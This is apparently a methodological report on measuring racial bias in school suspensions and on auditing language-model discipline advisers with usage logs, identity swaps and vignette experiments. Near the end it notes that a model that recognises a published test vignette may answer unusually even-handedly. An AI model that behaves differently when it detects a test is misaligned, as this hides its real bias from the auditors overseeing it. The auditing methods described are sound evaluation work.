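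Earlier discipline is harder to account for. Many schools require longer suspensions for repeat offences, and a researcher who ignores a student's record may mistake the effect of that rule for bias. Liu and colleagues give the example of a black student who is suspended for five days and a white student who is suspended for two after the same fight. In data that contain only suspensions, both appear to be first offenders, but the black student had two earlier referrals and the white student had none. However, if a teacher wrote those referrals for conduct that she ignored in white students, adjusting for them treats her bias as a legitimate reason for the longer suspension.

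Researchers can show how much accounting for past records matters by reporting results with and without it. In North Carolina, adjusting for earlier referrals reduced the gap from 0.046 days to 0.033. Among students with no earlier referral at their school, the gap was 0.040 days. In Louisiana, the gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 days whether or not the sample excluded students with earlier fights or suspensions. Past records seem to explain some of the gap but not most of it.

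Shi and Zhu define racial bias broadly, so that it includes harsher treatment of black students because they are poorer or because their parents complain less. Adjusting for student characteristics and test scores reduced the gap in grades 4 to 9 from 0.042 days to 0.015, though it remained 0.042 among students with no earlier referrals. Researchers can't use school records to fully separate responses to race from responses to factors correlated with it, such as income and achievement. Both Barrett and colleagues and Liu and colleagues call the gaps they found evidence of "intentional discrimination", a phrase from the 2014 federal guidance, but their data don't show what administrators intended.

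### Fights between students of the same race

An administrator may take more care to punish a black student and a white student consistently if they were in the same fight than if they were in separate fights in different weeks, because she knows that others may notice a difference. *Does the salience of race mitigate gaps in disciplinary outcomes?* (Raze and Waddell, 2024) tested this idea with 15,695 disciplinary records from boys' fights in Washington State. All the fights fell into a state category that excludes both minor tussles and fights that caused injuries such as broken bones or cuts needing stitches.

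Raze and Waddell found no statistically significant difference in punishment between white students and students of colour who fought each other. But schools gave longer suspensions when everyone in the fight was a student of colour than when everyone was white. Among students in the same school, grade and year, this gap was 0.16 days in elementary school, 0.32 in middle school and 0.69 in high school. Students of colour who fought a white student received about the same punishment as white students who fought each other.

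The middle school estimate for mixed fights was 0.05 days, the same as in Louisiana, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it doesn't establish that there was no gap. The gaps between same-race fights are much larger, but they measure bias only if fights among students of colour were no more serious than fights among white students. Raze and Waddell doubt that severity explains the pattern, because students of colour would have to deserve harsher punishment only when no white student was involved. Severity could still explain it, since students may fight differently with different opponents. If their interpretation is right, same-incident studies measure bias in the setting where administrators are most careful, and the 0.05 days is a lower bound.

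### How referral changes the comparison

All of these studies begin after an adult has reported a student. *Troublemakers?* (Liu, Penner and Gao, 2023) examines the reporting itself, using four years of records from the same California district. It traces 75,229 referrals to the teachers who wrote them. About a third of teachers wrote at least one referral in a given year. The top 5 percent of those teachers averaged about one referral every four school days and wrote 34.8 percent of all referrals.

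In this paper, among students with at least one referral, black students received 3.4 more referrals a year than white students, or about 1.6 more excluding the top referrers. Maryland Today reported these differences as ratios. More than half of the full gap came from defiance, disruption and interpersonal offences. Black students made up 12 percent of the students in the top referrers' classrooms and 27 percent of the students those teachers referred. We can't tell how much of the gap was unfair, because the records don't show what other students did without being referred.

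Only about 4 percent of the district's referrals led to a suspension, so a study of suspensions would miss nearly all of them. The top referrers raised the black-white gap in suspensions only slightly, from about 0.15 per student to 0.17. One reason is that they often referred students of colour for minor offences. When teachers refer one group for milder conduct on average, a fair administrator will suspend in a smaller share of that group's cases.

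The resulting rates can be misleading, as a hypothetical school shows. Its black students and its white students are each involved in 500 mild and 500 serious incidents. Teachers refer every serious incident, but they refer 20 percent of white students' mild incidents and 60 percent of black students'. A neutral adviser, human or machine, recommends suspension in 10 percent of mild cases and 50 percent of serious ones for both groups. A biased adviser uses the same rates for white students but recommends suspension for black students in 20 percent of mild cases and 60 percent of serious ones.

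| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Mild incidents referred | 100 | 300 |
| Serious incidents referred | 500 | 500 |
| Total referrals | 600 | 800 |
| Suspensions, neutral adviser | 10 + 250 = 260 | 30 + 250 = 280 |
| Share of referrals, neutral adviser | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Suspensions, biased adviser | 10 + 250 = 260 | 60 + 300 = 360 |
| Share of referrals, biased adviser | 43.3% | 45.0% |

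The neutral adviser seems to favour black students by more than 8 points only because their referrals include more mild cases. The biased adviser seems almost unbiased, with a gap of only 1.7 points. A bias of about 8.3 points at each level would make the two rates equal. If teachers had instead referred more of white students' mild incidents, a neutral adviser would have seemed biased against black students.

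The finding by Skiba and colleagues that about a third of each group's referrals led to suspension is therefore consistent with two explanations. Administrators may have been neutral and the referrals equally serious, or black students may have been referred for milder conduct on average and administrators may have treated them more harshly.

Separating the cases by severity solves the problem if severity has been recorded accurately. In the example, the biased adviser's rates for mild cases would be 10 and 20 percent, revealing a difference that can be hidden when severity is left out. But suppose teachers describe 100 of the 300 mild incidents involving black students as serious. The neutral adviser, who knows only the description, now recommends suspension for 20 of the 200 incidents described as mild and 50 of the 100 described as serious. At each recorded level of severity, it recommends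 suspension at the same rate for black and white students. Yet it has recommended suspension in 70 of the 300 mild incidents involving black students, or 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for white students. Adjusting for a biased record of severity can therefore hide the teachers' bias.

### Auditing a model's usage logs

A usage log stores staff's prompts to a model and its answers. Suppose a vendor reports that its tool recommended suspension for 43 percent of the white students and 45 percent of the black students that administrators asked about last year. As the example shows, those figures are compatible with a penalty of 10 percentage points for black students, or with no penalty if the black students' cases were slightly more serious. Whether the rates are similar or different, vendors and critics shouldn't offer them as proof that a tool is fair or biased.

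Logs add a further stage of selection. An administrator may handle routine cases alone and ask the model only about difficult ones, and what counts as difficult may vary with the student. A district could check for this by comparing the log with the full set of referrals, but it would still have no record of the incidents that teachers chose not to refer.

To compare similar cases, an auditor needs a measure of severity that doesn't come from the model. One option is to remove names and other identity cues from the prompts and ask several people to rate the conduct described. The student's identity then can't influence the raters, but a teacher's loaded wording still can, so video or independent witness accounts would be better where they exist. The auditor should also report results with and without adjustment for earlier referrals, because a model that uses a student's history may pass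 on past bias even if it doesn't use race.

The same-incident design also works on logs. When administrators ask a model about both students in a fight, an auditor can compare the two recommendations. The obstacle is sample size. Incidents involving one black and one white student were only about 2 percent of the relevant infractions in North Carolina. Suppose a model's recommended punishments differed between the two students as often as actual punishments did in Louisiana, and were longer for the black student 2 percentage points more often than for the white student. An auditor would then need roughly 4,000 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which is more than most districts could collect.

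The auditor should also separate prompts that describe both students from prompts that describe only one. If models resemble the administrators in Washington, they may be more consistent when both students appear together, and an audit based on those prompts would understate the bias in prompts that describe only one student. An auditor could test whether models behave this way by submitting the same cases in both forms.

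Logs have one large advantage over school records. A complete log contains everything the model received, whereas a researcher who studies principals never sees everything a principal knew about a case. An auditor can therefore run the name-change test on real cases, although how staff chose those cases still limits how far the result applies to other incidents.

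## Using real referral reports to test a model

Even a complete usage log contains only an adult's account of what a student did, and a model can carry any bias in that account into its advice. Auditors can use real referrals to measure how a model responds to a student's identity, but they need a second comparison to measure any bias introduced by the adult who wrote the referral.

### How bias enters a written report

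The offence label often matters most. Codes of conduct usually attach a range of punishments to each offence, so a model given a report of "assault" starts from a harsher range than one given a report of "fighting", even if the rest of the report describes the same shoving match. Adjectives and verbs have a less direct effect, by making the same act sound angrier or calmer. A longer report may list more of the student's actions, giving the model more to respond to. The writer can also leave out context, such as the classmate who had been throwing paper at the student for ten minutes, and these omissions are the hardest to detect because nothing in the text reveals them.

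*School Discipline Practices* (2018), a thesis on 86 referrals from one district, found similar themes in teachers' language. Some referrals described specific behaviour, while others used subjective wording, elaborated, interpreted the student's intent or never specified the incident.

Markowitz, Kittelman and colleagues analysed a much larger set of referral comments, more than 3.5 million from thousands of US schools, in *Taking Note of Our Biases* (Educational Researcher, 2023). They summarise the work in The Conversation, in *We analyzed over 3.5 million written teacher comments about students*. They report that teachers wrote more about incidents involving black students than white students, and used more negative emotion words, such as "anger" and "disrespectful", and more verbs, such as "hit". Comments about Asian and Hispanic students were shorter than those about white students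 and had fewer negative emotion words and verbs. Comments about boys were longer than comments about girls and had more negative emotion words, verbs and impersonal pronouns such as "it".

The researchers interpret these patterns as signs of implicit bias. However, the comments describe different incidents, and a fight takes more verbs to describe than a missed detention, so some of the difference could come from what the students did. The differences may also be small, since gaps that no reader would notice can be statistically significant in a sample of millions. For example, *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, a text analysis of 1.8 million critical care records, found statistically significant ethnic differences in the use of negative emotion terms, but these terms made up between 1.36 and 1.42 percent of the words for every ethnic group.

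An auditor can test whether such wording affects a model by changing a report's label, length or adjectives while keeping the facts the same and seeing whether the advice changes.

### Swapping identities in real documents

To test whether a student's identity affects the model's advice, the auditor collects real referral reports, removes the details that signal each student's group, inserts new identity cues at random, and compares the advice across versions of the same report. Because the rest of the text is identical, neither the seriousness of the incident nor the teacher's wording can explain a difference in the advice.

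*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test how models rate applicants for teaching jobs. An earlier version, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), describes the procedure. The researchers obtained 1,373 applications to a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, and transcribed the interviews.

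The researchers removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges, along with details that might contradict a new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, for a total of 6,408. They gave each version matching pronouns, a name drawn at random from 20 that strongly signalled the intended group, and one of three similar Texas universities, chosen without regard to race or sex.

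Each model summarised the candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The researchers separately asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time. Without this check, a finding of no difference could mean that the models had missed the cue.

The 11 models in the published audit, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, slightly favoured women over men, and black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over white ones. In the *Supplemental Material*, the researchers convert these gaps into hiring rates and find differences of a few percentage points, which are largest when an employer hires only the top scorers. Repeated ratings of the same application varied by around half a point, so a tester who compared one answer for each of two names would learn almost nothing. The researchers calculated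 that their full experiment, however, could detect an average difference of 0.1 points.

They also varied the set-up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidelines against employment discrimination.

Missing answers can distort the comparison. Mixtral 8x7B, one of the Mistral models, failed to give a usable rating about a quarter of the time, and did so 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for white ones. An auditor of discipline advice should count refusals as outcomes, because a principal may get no answer about one student and a lenient suggestion about another.

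Referrals would be harder to redact than job applications because a report may mention a sibling, the girls' volleyball team or a class for English learners. Sometimes the student's identity is part of the incident, as when a teacher refers a boy for wearing a durag, and inserting a new identity would make the report implausible. The auditor has to exclude such reports and should state how many there were, since unequal treatment may be especially common among them. Limiting the number of reports from each teacher also helps, because a few frequent referrers could otherwise supply much of the sample.

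Gaebler and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other tasks, and results differ even within hiring. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues describe an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models also favoured women but disadvantaged black men. Gaebler's team tested models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. We can't infer from these hiring results whether a current model would treat any group of students more harshly, or which group it would be.

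### Detecting the writer's bias

An identity swap leaves the writer's words the same in both versions, so it measures only the model's response to the identity cue.

To measure the effect of the wording, the auditor needs reports by people who saw the same behaviour from students of different groups. Suppose teachers watch a filmed incident, some with a black student and others with a white student doing the same things, and write referrals. The auditor then gives every referral to the model under both a black student's name and a white student's name. The model might recommend suspension at these rates:

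| | With a black student's name | With a white student's name |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals about the black student | 47% | 45% |
| Referrals about the white student | 32% | 30% |

Changing the name moves the rate by 2 percentage points in either row, and an identity swap would detect only this difference. Changing the referral while keeping the name moves the rate by 15 points. In ordinary use, the referral about the black student comes with a black student's name, so the rates would be 47 and 30 percent. The teachers' wording would account for 15 points of that 17-point gap.

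*Educator biases and organizational climates, together, produce racially disparate school discipline* (Owens, 2023) describes an experiment that produced suitable texts. More than 1,300 teachers from nearly 300 US middle and high schools each watched a video of a black, Latino or white teenage actor misbehaving in the same way, for example by slamming a door or texting during a test. The teachers described what he had done and said whether they would send him to the principal's office. They used more blaming language, such as "disobedient", for black boys than for white or Latino boys. They were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to refer a black boy than a white one, and Owens attributes about a quarter of that gap to the greater blame.

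This suggests that a model might reproduce only part of the teachers' bias, because it receives their words but not their other reasons for making a referral. However, Owens's measure of blame may miss features of the text that affect a model, and teachers may write more carefully for a researcher than after a bad lesson. The experiment also covered only boys and a few kinds of misbehaviour.

Owens also found that teachers in schools with many black and Latino students saw the filmed behaviour as more blameworthy, whatever the race of the boy in the video. This difference could affect how they word their reports, so a model could give harsher advice in those schools even if each teacher there wrote about every student in the same way.

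The auditor can compare a teacher's referral with an account by another adult who was present, or by someone who watched the camera footage without having read the referral. The auditor removes identity cues from both accounts and measures how much harsher the model's advice is for the referral than for the other account. Suppose the model recommends suspension more often when given the referral, by 10 percentage points for black students and 2 for white students. The 8-point difference suggests that teachers describe black students' conduct more harshly, although a second witness may share the teacher's bias and silent footage won't capture an insult. The comparison also excludes incidents that nobody reported.

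### Removing names as a remedy

If a tool deletes students' names before the model reads the text, the names can't affect the model's advice. The tool will therefore pass any name-swap test, even if it responds to other signs of a student's race. Gaebler and colleagues point out that passing the test would offer limited assurance in such a case.

They tested redaction on the original applications, which came from people with different experience and interview answers. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signals had little effect on the differences between groups in how often GPT-3.5 gave high ratings. We would expect this if inserted names change hiring rates by only a few percentage points and most of the difference comes from the rest of the application. In the *Supplemental Material*, a statistical classifier predicted applicants' race and sex almost as well from the redacted text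 as from the original. The redacted text therefore still contained signals of identity, but this doesn't prove that the models used them.

The Manhattan Institute (2026) reports a more favourable result from tests by David Rozado. Disparities in models' decisions shrank greatly or disappeared when he removed cues such as explicit gender or ethnicity fields, though he acknowledges that names can still act as signals. The two results are compatible because removing a cue removes only the disparity it caused. That could be nearly all of the disparity among otherwise identical candidates but very little of it among real applicants.

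Writing style can affect a model's judgement even when no name is present. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer, intended to keep the content the same, and asked two open models to grade all of them out of 10. The prompt told the models to ignore grammar, informal language and writing style, but both still gave the altered essays lower marks:

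| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six essay penalties were statistically significant, compared with only one of the 12 results for mathematics and programming. This matters for discipline because deciding how seriously to treat an incident is more like judging an essay than checking a sum. But the study was small, and no independent graders confirmed that the informal essays were as good as the originals. Slang can make an argument less precise, so part of the penalty may have been for content. Both models are also well behind those available in late 2026.

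A referral is mostly in the teacher's words. The student's language appears in quotations, where dialect may signal race, and in the written statements that some schools collect after a fight. If an administrator pastes both students' statements into the prompt, the model might favour the more fluent writer even if the prompt includes neither name. Paraphrasing the statements would hide the students' style but could also change the evidence.

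Some identity cues are relevant to the decision. Before US schools remove a student with a disability for more than 10 school days in a row for breaking a rule, they must consider whether the disability caused the behaviour. A model is unlikely to raise this issue if the report omits the disability. We think schools should routinely delete names, because a name has no bearing on what punishment is fair, but decide case by case whether to remove other details.

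### Access to reports and student privacy

Gaebler's team could use a public records request because the documents came from adults applying for public jobs. Student records are much harder to obtain because US federal law generally requires a parent's consent before a school discloses records that identify a student. Markowitz and colleagues used comments from a web application in which schools record referrals. According to The Conversation, when schools buy the application, they can agree to let researchers use their data with identifying details removed.

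Public collections of reports on student behaviour are rare. *Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of 1,492 case studies of challenging behaviour, written by 241 trainee teachers during placements in Czech schools. Each case describes the situation, the student's background, the teacher's response and the perceived outcome. The researchers know of no other public dataset of situations from whole-class teaching, and they think strict privacy requirements are part of the reason.

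An auditor could take the situation and background from one of these cases, leave out the teacher's response, insert different identities, and ask a model for advice. The collection is especially useful for testing disability cues because 583 cases list a diagnosis (most often ADHD) that the auditor could remove or change. The collection has no field for race or ethnicity.

The cases also differ from referrals in purpose, since the trainees wrote them to get feedback on their own teaching, while teachers write referrals to get an administrator to act on a student's behaviour. Štefánik and colleagues translated the cases into English with GPT 5.2 and estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the translations contain a typo or unnatural phrasing. The translation may also have softened or sharpened the trainees' language, so an auditor studying wording should work from the Czech originals, which are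 also public.

The researchers used software to replace names and specific dates and places, and then had people check the texts. The trainees gave written consent, but the students' privacy depends on this anonymisation. The cases still include ages, hobbies and diagnoses, so a classmate might recognise a student from an unusual combination.

Removing details for privacy is also different from removing them for an audit. "The student who set off the fire alarm at graduation" could identify one person to the whole school without signalling race or sex. Mentioning a hijab signals religion and sex but may not identify anyone in a large school.

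Štefánik and colleagues tested only models they could run on their own computers, partly because sharing sensitive classroom data with outside companies may not be safe. Auditors of a commercial chatbot usually have to send the reports to the company that runs it. A district whose contract already allows staff to enter student records could run the identity swaps itself and publish only the resulting rates, so outside researchers would never need to see the reports.

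## Vignette experiments with teachers

In a vignette experiment, researchers write or film a short case, vary a chosen detail such as the student's name, and keep the rest the same. Each participant normally sees one randomly chosen version, then rates the behaviour or chooses a response. Because the researchers invent the incident, they know exactly what the student did and don't need anyone's records.

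Because teachers are randomly assigned to read about Darnell or Greg, the two groups should be about equally strict and experienced. They also judge the same conduct by a student with the same record, so researchers don't have to work out who started the fight or whether an earlier teacher exaggerated. If the teachers who read about Darnell respond more harshly, and the difference is larger than chance would produce, the name caused it. Race may not be the only reason, since a name can also suggest a family's income.

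### The two-infraction experiment

*Two Strikes* (Okonofua and Eberhardt, 2015) introduced a design that several later studies reuse. Teachers read the disciplinary record of a fictional boy with two minor infractions, one for insubordination and one for disturbing the class. The boy was named Darnell or Deshawn in some records and Greg or Jake in others. The first experiment had 53 teachers and the second had 191, according to *Students' Race Affects How Teachers Judge Misbehavior, Study Says* (Moeny, 2015).

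In *When policy and psychology meet*, Okonofua, Perez and Darling-Hammond (2020) print the incidents from a later version. In one, the boy arrives late on a test day, ignores the teacher's request for his tardy pass, slams it on her desk when she asks again, and stomps to his seat. In the other, he refuses to work and calls the teacher "crazy". The incidents are three days apart and appear in random order. After each one, teachers rate how severe the behaviour was, how much it hindered order and how irritating the student is, and the researchers combine these ratings into a score for "feeling troubled". In a separate question, teachers say how severely he should be disciplined. After the second incident, they also say whether they would call him a troublemaker and whether they see a pattern.

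In the 2015 study, the student's name made little difference after the first infraction. After the second, teachers in the first experiment rated how severe the discipline should be at just over 5 out of 7 for the black student and just over 4 for the white student, according to the magazine Mother Jones. In the second experiment, teachers were also more likely to see a pattern in the black student's behaviour and to imagine suspending him in the future, though these differences were smaller. Okonofua and Eberhardt call this the "black-escalation effect".

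Percentages make the one-point gap harder to interpret. Science News Explores' *How schools can reduce excessive discipline of their Black students* says the scale has five points and describes the result as 30 percent harsher discipline, while Mother Jones divides one point by seven and gets 14 percent. Neither figure means that black students would receive 30 or 14 percent more suspensions. The scale starts at 1 and has no true zero, so the percentage difference between two ratings depends on how the scale is numbered. A rating of 5 is 25 percent higher than a rating of 4, but if the scale started at 0, the same two ratings would be 4 and 3, a difference of 33 percent.

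The first experiment was also small. If teachers' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a one-point gap between two groups of about 26 would have a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.8, so the true gap could be trivial or very large.

### Principals and assistant principals

Administrators usually decide on suspensions, so Jarvis and Okonofua ran a version of the experiment with them, reported in *School Deferred* (2019). They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Atlanta Black Star reports a sample of 85 principals and assistant principals, while Jarvis, in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes assistant principals from one large district.

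These administrators recommended harsher discipline for the black student after both infractions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings were 20 percent higher after the first and 29 percent higher after the second, according to the news report *Black kids more likely to be suspended than white kids over same behavior* (2019). They treated a black student's first offence about as severely as a white student's second. Jarvis and Okonofua were reluctant to translate the ratings into probabilities of punishment.

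They attribute the harsher ratings to administrators being more likely to see the black student as a troublemaker. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the experiment randomised the student's name but not whether administrators saw the student as a troublemaker. An administrator who already wants a harsh punishment may be quicker to agree that the student is a troublemaker.

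A larger study did not find the same gap. In *Principal Beliefs Predict Responses to Individual Students' Misbehavior*, Ferguson and colleagues (2023) recruited 234 principals from across the United States. Each read two referrals, one for insubordination and one for disruption, about either a black or a white student. The student's race had no statistically significant effect on how severely the principals wanted to discipline him. The paper reports 16 tests involving race across four outcomes. Three had p-values below 0.05 (0.016, 0.047 and 0.049), and they did not form a consistent pattern.

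Principals' views of what discipline is for did predict severity. Those who agreed more strongly that schools should remove disruptive students recommended harsher discipline and more days of detention. Their schools also suspended a larger share of students in federal data for 2017–18, which is some evidence that principals' survey answers are related to what happens in their schools.

Ferguson and colleagues, who include Jarvis and Okonofua, suggest that less biased principals may have been more likely to take part, or that participants gave socially acceptable answers. Both are possible, but the same concerns apply to the earlier studies that found a gap. The first study may also have used an unusual district, or its small sample may have exaggerated the effect. With the national study's 234 participants and the same assumed spread of 1.5 points, the margin of error would be about 0.4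 points, so the study would probably have detected a gap of a full point. We would therefore give the national study more weight when estimating how principals generally respond to these referrals, but we would not conclude that race never affects their responses.

### Preschool staff and the teacher's own race

Gilliam, Maupin and colleagues (2016), in *Do Early Educators' Implicit Biases Regarding Sex and Race Relate to Behavior Expectations*, studied 132 early childhood staff at a large professional conference. Participants read about a four-year-old called DeShawn, Jake, Latoya or Emily who snatches toys, hits people and sometimes scratches other children hard enough to leave marks. Half also read about the child's home, where the father is mostly absent and the mother has depression and three jobs. Participants rated the behaviour's severity from 1 to 5, said how likely they were to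 recommend suspension or expulsion, and suggested a number of days.

Neither the child's race nor the child's sex affected the recommendations to suspend or expel. Participants rated the behaviour as slightly more severe when the child was white, by 0.33 standard deviations, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The participant's own race made the severity ratings more complicated:

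| Participants | Without family background | With family background |
|---|---|---|
| White staff | White child rated more severely, by 0.51 standard deviations | Almost no difference (0.07) |
| Black staff | Black child rated more severely, by 0.62 | White child rated more severely, by 2.53 |

The last figure is very large for a study of this kind and probably unreliable. Only 22 percent of the sample, or about 29 people, was black, so an even split would leave around seven black participants in each combination of child's race and background information.

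Black staff also recommended longer exclusions than white staff, whatever the child's race. The research brief gives the same test statistics for this result and for the interaction shown in the table, so one of them may be a copying error.

Gilliam and colleagues explain the white staff's ratings by "shifting standards". If teachers expect black children to behave worse, they may rate the same behaviour as less severe in a black child, because "severe" comes to mean "severe for a child like this". A rating scale could then hide a stereotype or even reverse its apparent effect. This is a good reason to ask for a number of days, whose meaning doesn't shift in this way.

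White staff might instead have been reluctant to criticise a black child. Gilliam and colleagues think another task makes this less likely. The same participants watched films of preschoolers and looked for signs of trouble, although the films contained no challenging behaviour. They spent more time looking at black children, and 42 percent said the black boy needed most of their attention, compared with 34 percent for the white boy. However, participants chose among only four children, and one may have moved more or faced the camera more often.

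### Filmed misbehaviour and differences between schools

The video experiment in *Double Jeopardy* (Owens, 2022) avoids some of these problems because teachers made a concrete decision about whether to send the boy to the principal's office. It was also much larger than the other studies.

Teachers blamed black boys more than white boys, but this explained only part of the 6.6-point gap in referrals. They were still more likely to refer the black boy when they viewed the behaviour equally negatively. One explanation Owens considers is that teachers expect fewer complaints from black parents, or less resistance from the principal, when they punish a black student. If so, much of the gap would remain even if teachers interpreted black and white boys' behaviour the same way.

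Owens did not find significant bias against Latino boys. In her companion paper, *Seeing Behavior as Black, Brown, or White*, the blame results for Latino boys pointed in the same direction as those for black boys but were not significant. She attributes part of Latino students' higher discipline rates to the schools they typically attend, where teachers blamed all boys more. This comparison between schools is weaker evidence than the comparison between boys because Owens could not randomise where teachers worked, as she did with the videos they watched. Stricter teachers may choose or stay in certain schools.

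Video also includes details that text leaves out. A teacher sees the boy's race instead of inferring it from a name, but also sees his face, build and acting. One actor may slam the door a little harder than another, even when both follow the same script.

### From a survey answer to a real decision

Vignette experiments could understate or overstate racial bias in how teachers discipline students. A teacher in an experiment won't have to phone a parent or see the student again the next morning. If teachers punish black students more because they expect fewer complaints, a hypothetical case may leave out part of the bias. But the teacher also knows only what the vignette says about the student, and a teacher who knows that a real student's brother is in hospital has less reason to rely on a stereotype.

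Participants who guess a study's purpose may hide their views. In their 2020 experiments, Okonofua and colleagues addressed this by asking teachers what they thought the survey was about and excluding those who said it was testing racial bias. This method doesn't exclude teachers who guessed the purpose but didn't say so.

Those teachers were also volunteers, and the preschool staff had chosen to attend a conference. Even a representative sample would weight every teacher equally, but in the California district with detailed referral records, a small group of teachers wrote about a third of all referrals, so the attitudes of a few people could matter far more than the average.

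Changing how teachers see a student doesn't always change the discipline they recommend. In one of the 2020 experiments, 243 teachers read about a black or a white student. Some also did exercises that encouraged them to consider the student's perspective and to believe that students and relationships can improve. Among teachers who read about the black student, the exercises reduced the "troublemaker" label by 0.47 standard deviations and the expectation of a future suspension by 0.51. They reduced the severity of the recommended discipline by only 0.32, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The exercises would therefore have looked more effective if the experiment had measured only the label instead of only the discipline.

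The cases are also few and similar. The two-infraction design uses insubordination and disruption, both subjective infractions, and the preschool study used a single case of serious, persistent misbehaviour. We cannot infer from these results how teachers would respond to a student caught with a knife.

Critics argue that vignette experiments can't explain disparities in real schools at all, because they remove information that teachers normally use. *Controlled lab experiments are one of many useful scientific methods to investigate bias* (Okonofua, 2022) accepts that laboratory experiments alone can't fully explain complex events, but defends them as one method among several. Jasperse, Stillerman and Amodio (2022), writing mainly about policing, agree that experiments leave out important context, but argue that the missing factors may add to bias instead of cancelling it. We think the experiments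 establish that a student's apparent race can change how some educators judge identical conduct, though the experiments can't show what share of a district's suspension gap this causes.

### Running the same vignettes on a model

An auditor can give a language model the same incidents, names, questions and scales that the teachers received. The teachers' answers then provide a human benchmark, which an audit of a model alone lacks.

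The objection that vignettes leave out context is weaker for language models. A teacher normally knows much more about a student than a vignette contains, but a chatbot often has only what the teacher has typed, so a short account of an unfamiliar student's behaviour is close to its ordinary input.

The benchmark is useful for comparing overall severity as well as the racial gap. Suppose teachers give the black student 5.1 and the white student 4.1, while a model gives them 6.0 and 5.9. The model shows almost no racial gap, but it recommends harsher discipline for both students than the teachers do.

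Auditors should compare these gaps in scale points, not in standard deviations, because one model's repeated answers usually vary less than the answers of different teachers. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points for teachers' ratings and 0.2 points for a model's, a gap of half a standard deviation is 0.75 points for the teachers but only 0.1 points for the model.

The two-infraction sequence can become a conversation with two turns. The auditor describes the first incident, asks the discipline questions, and lets the model answer. In the next message, the auditor says that three days have passed, describes the second incident, and repeats the questions. The escalation gap is

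(second rating − first rating for the black student) − (second rating − first rating for the white student)

If a model gives both students 3.0 for the first incident, then gives Darnell 4.5 and Greg 4.0 for the second, the escalation gap is 0.5. A test with only the first incident would have found no difference. The auditor should also swap the order of the incidents, as the original researchers did, so that a more serious second incident can't be mistaken for escalation.

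In a conversation, the model's first answer is part of the input for its second, so a slightly harsher first answer about Darnell could lead to a harsher second one. To check this, the auditor can repeat the test with the same prewritten first answer for both students. If the gap disappears, it probably depended on the model's earlier answer. If it remains, the model is responding differently to the second incident or to the student's record.

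Teachers may not continue the same conversation three days later. If they start a new one, the model may have no information about the first incident unless they mention it or the product stores earlier chats. An administrator is more likely to paste in both referrals at once. An auditor who wants to cover these uses should test a single message containing both incidents as well as the two-turn version.

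The findings on preschool staff and schools suggest further variations. An auditor could add the family background paragraph, or describe the school as mostly white or mostly black and Latino, and see whether the advice changes. The user could also mention being a black or a white teacher. These additions would test how the model responds to a description of the user or school, not how a teacher's own background affects her judgement.

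Whether a model looks more or less biased than educators can depend on which human study it is compared with. A model with a gap of half a point looks better than the 53 teachers in the first experiment but worse than the national sample of principals, who showed no clear gap. An auditor should therefore name the benchmark and report its uncertainty. Being less biased than a group of teachers doesn't make a model's unequal advice acceptable.

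### Published vignettes and repeated answers

These experiments may be in a model's training data. The 2020 paper prints both incidents word for word, along with the names and an explanation of the hypothesis, and the preschool brief prints its entire vignette. A model that recognises the test may give unusually even-handed answers, as a teacher might after guessing its purpose. The model might also repeat the published pattern because it was trained on the study's findings.

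The auditor can ask the model in a separate conversation what the text seems to be testing. A correct answer is a sign that the model may have recognized the study, but a wrong one doesn't prove that it never saw it. A better check is to write new incidents with the same structure and seriousness. If the model treats Darnell and Greg equally in the published cases but not in the new ones, a likely explanation is that it recognized the published cases.

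New incidents, however, have no published human benchmark. To create one, the auditor has to recruit teachers to judge the new cases, and keep the text private until the model has been tested. This costs more than reusing an old vignette, but it lets the auditor include more kinds of misbehaviour.

Asking one model the same question 191 times isn't equivalent to asking 191 teachers. Teachers' answers vary with their experience, values and schools, which helps researchers estimate how other teachers would respond, whereas the model's answers vary because of randomness in how it generates text. The model's answers show how it responds to that wording, and telling it to imagine being a different teacher each time doesn't make them a survey of teachers.

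Large numbers of runs can also make a trivial difference look important. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of half a point, 5,000 answers for each name are enough to make a gap of 0.02 points statistically significant. The auditor would learn more by dividing those 10,000 answers among 100 different incidents, with 50 answers for each name per incident. The results would show whether the gap appears across many kinds of misbehaviour or only in the incident in which a boy slams his tardy pass on a desk.

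## Paired prompts and what can distort them

Auditors who have no referral reports and no teachers to survey can write the test cases themselves and change only an identity cue between versions. These paired-prompt audits are cheap and keep the student's conduct the same, but a difference in the model's answers isn't always caused by the student's race or sex.

### From fictitious job applicants to language models

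Since the civil rights movement, researchers have tested for discrimination by sending pairs of similar people, one black and one white, to apply for the same job or home. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a version that used fictitious résumés instead of people. They randomly gave each résumé a stereotypically black or white name, sent the résumés to employers, and found that those with white names received more callbacks.

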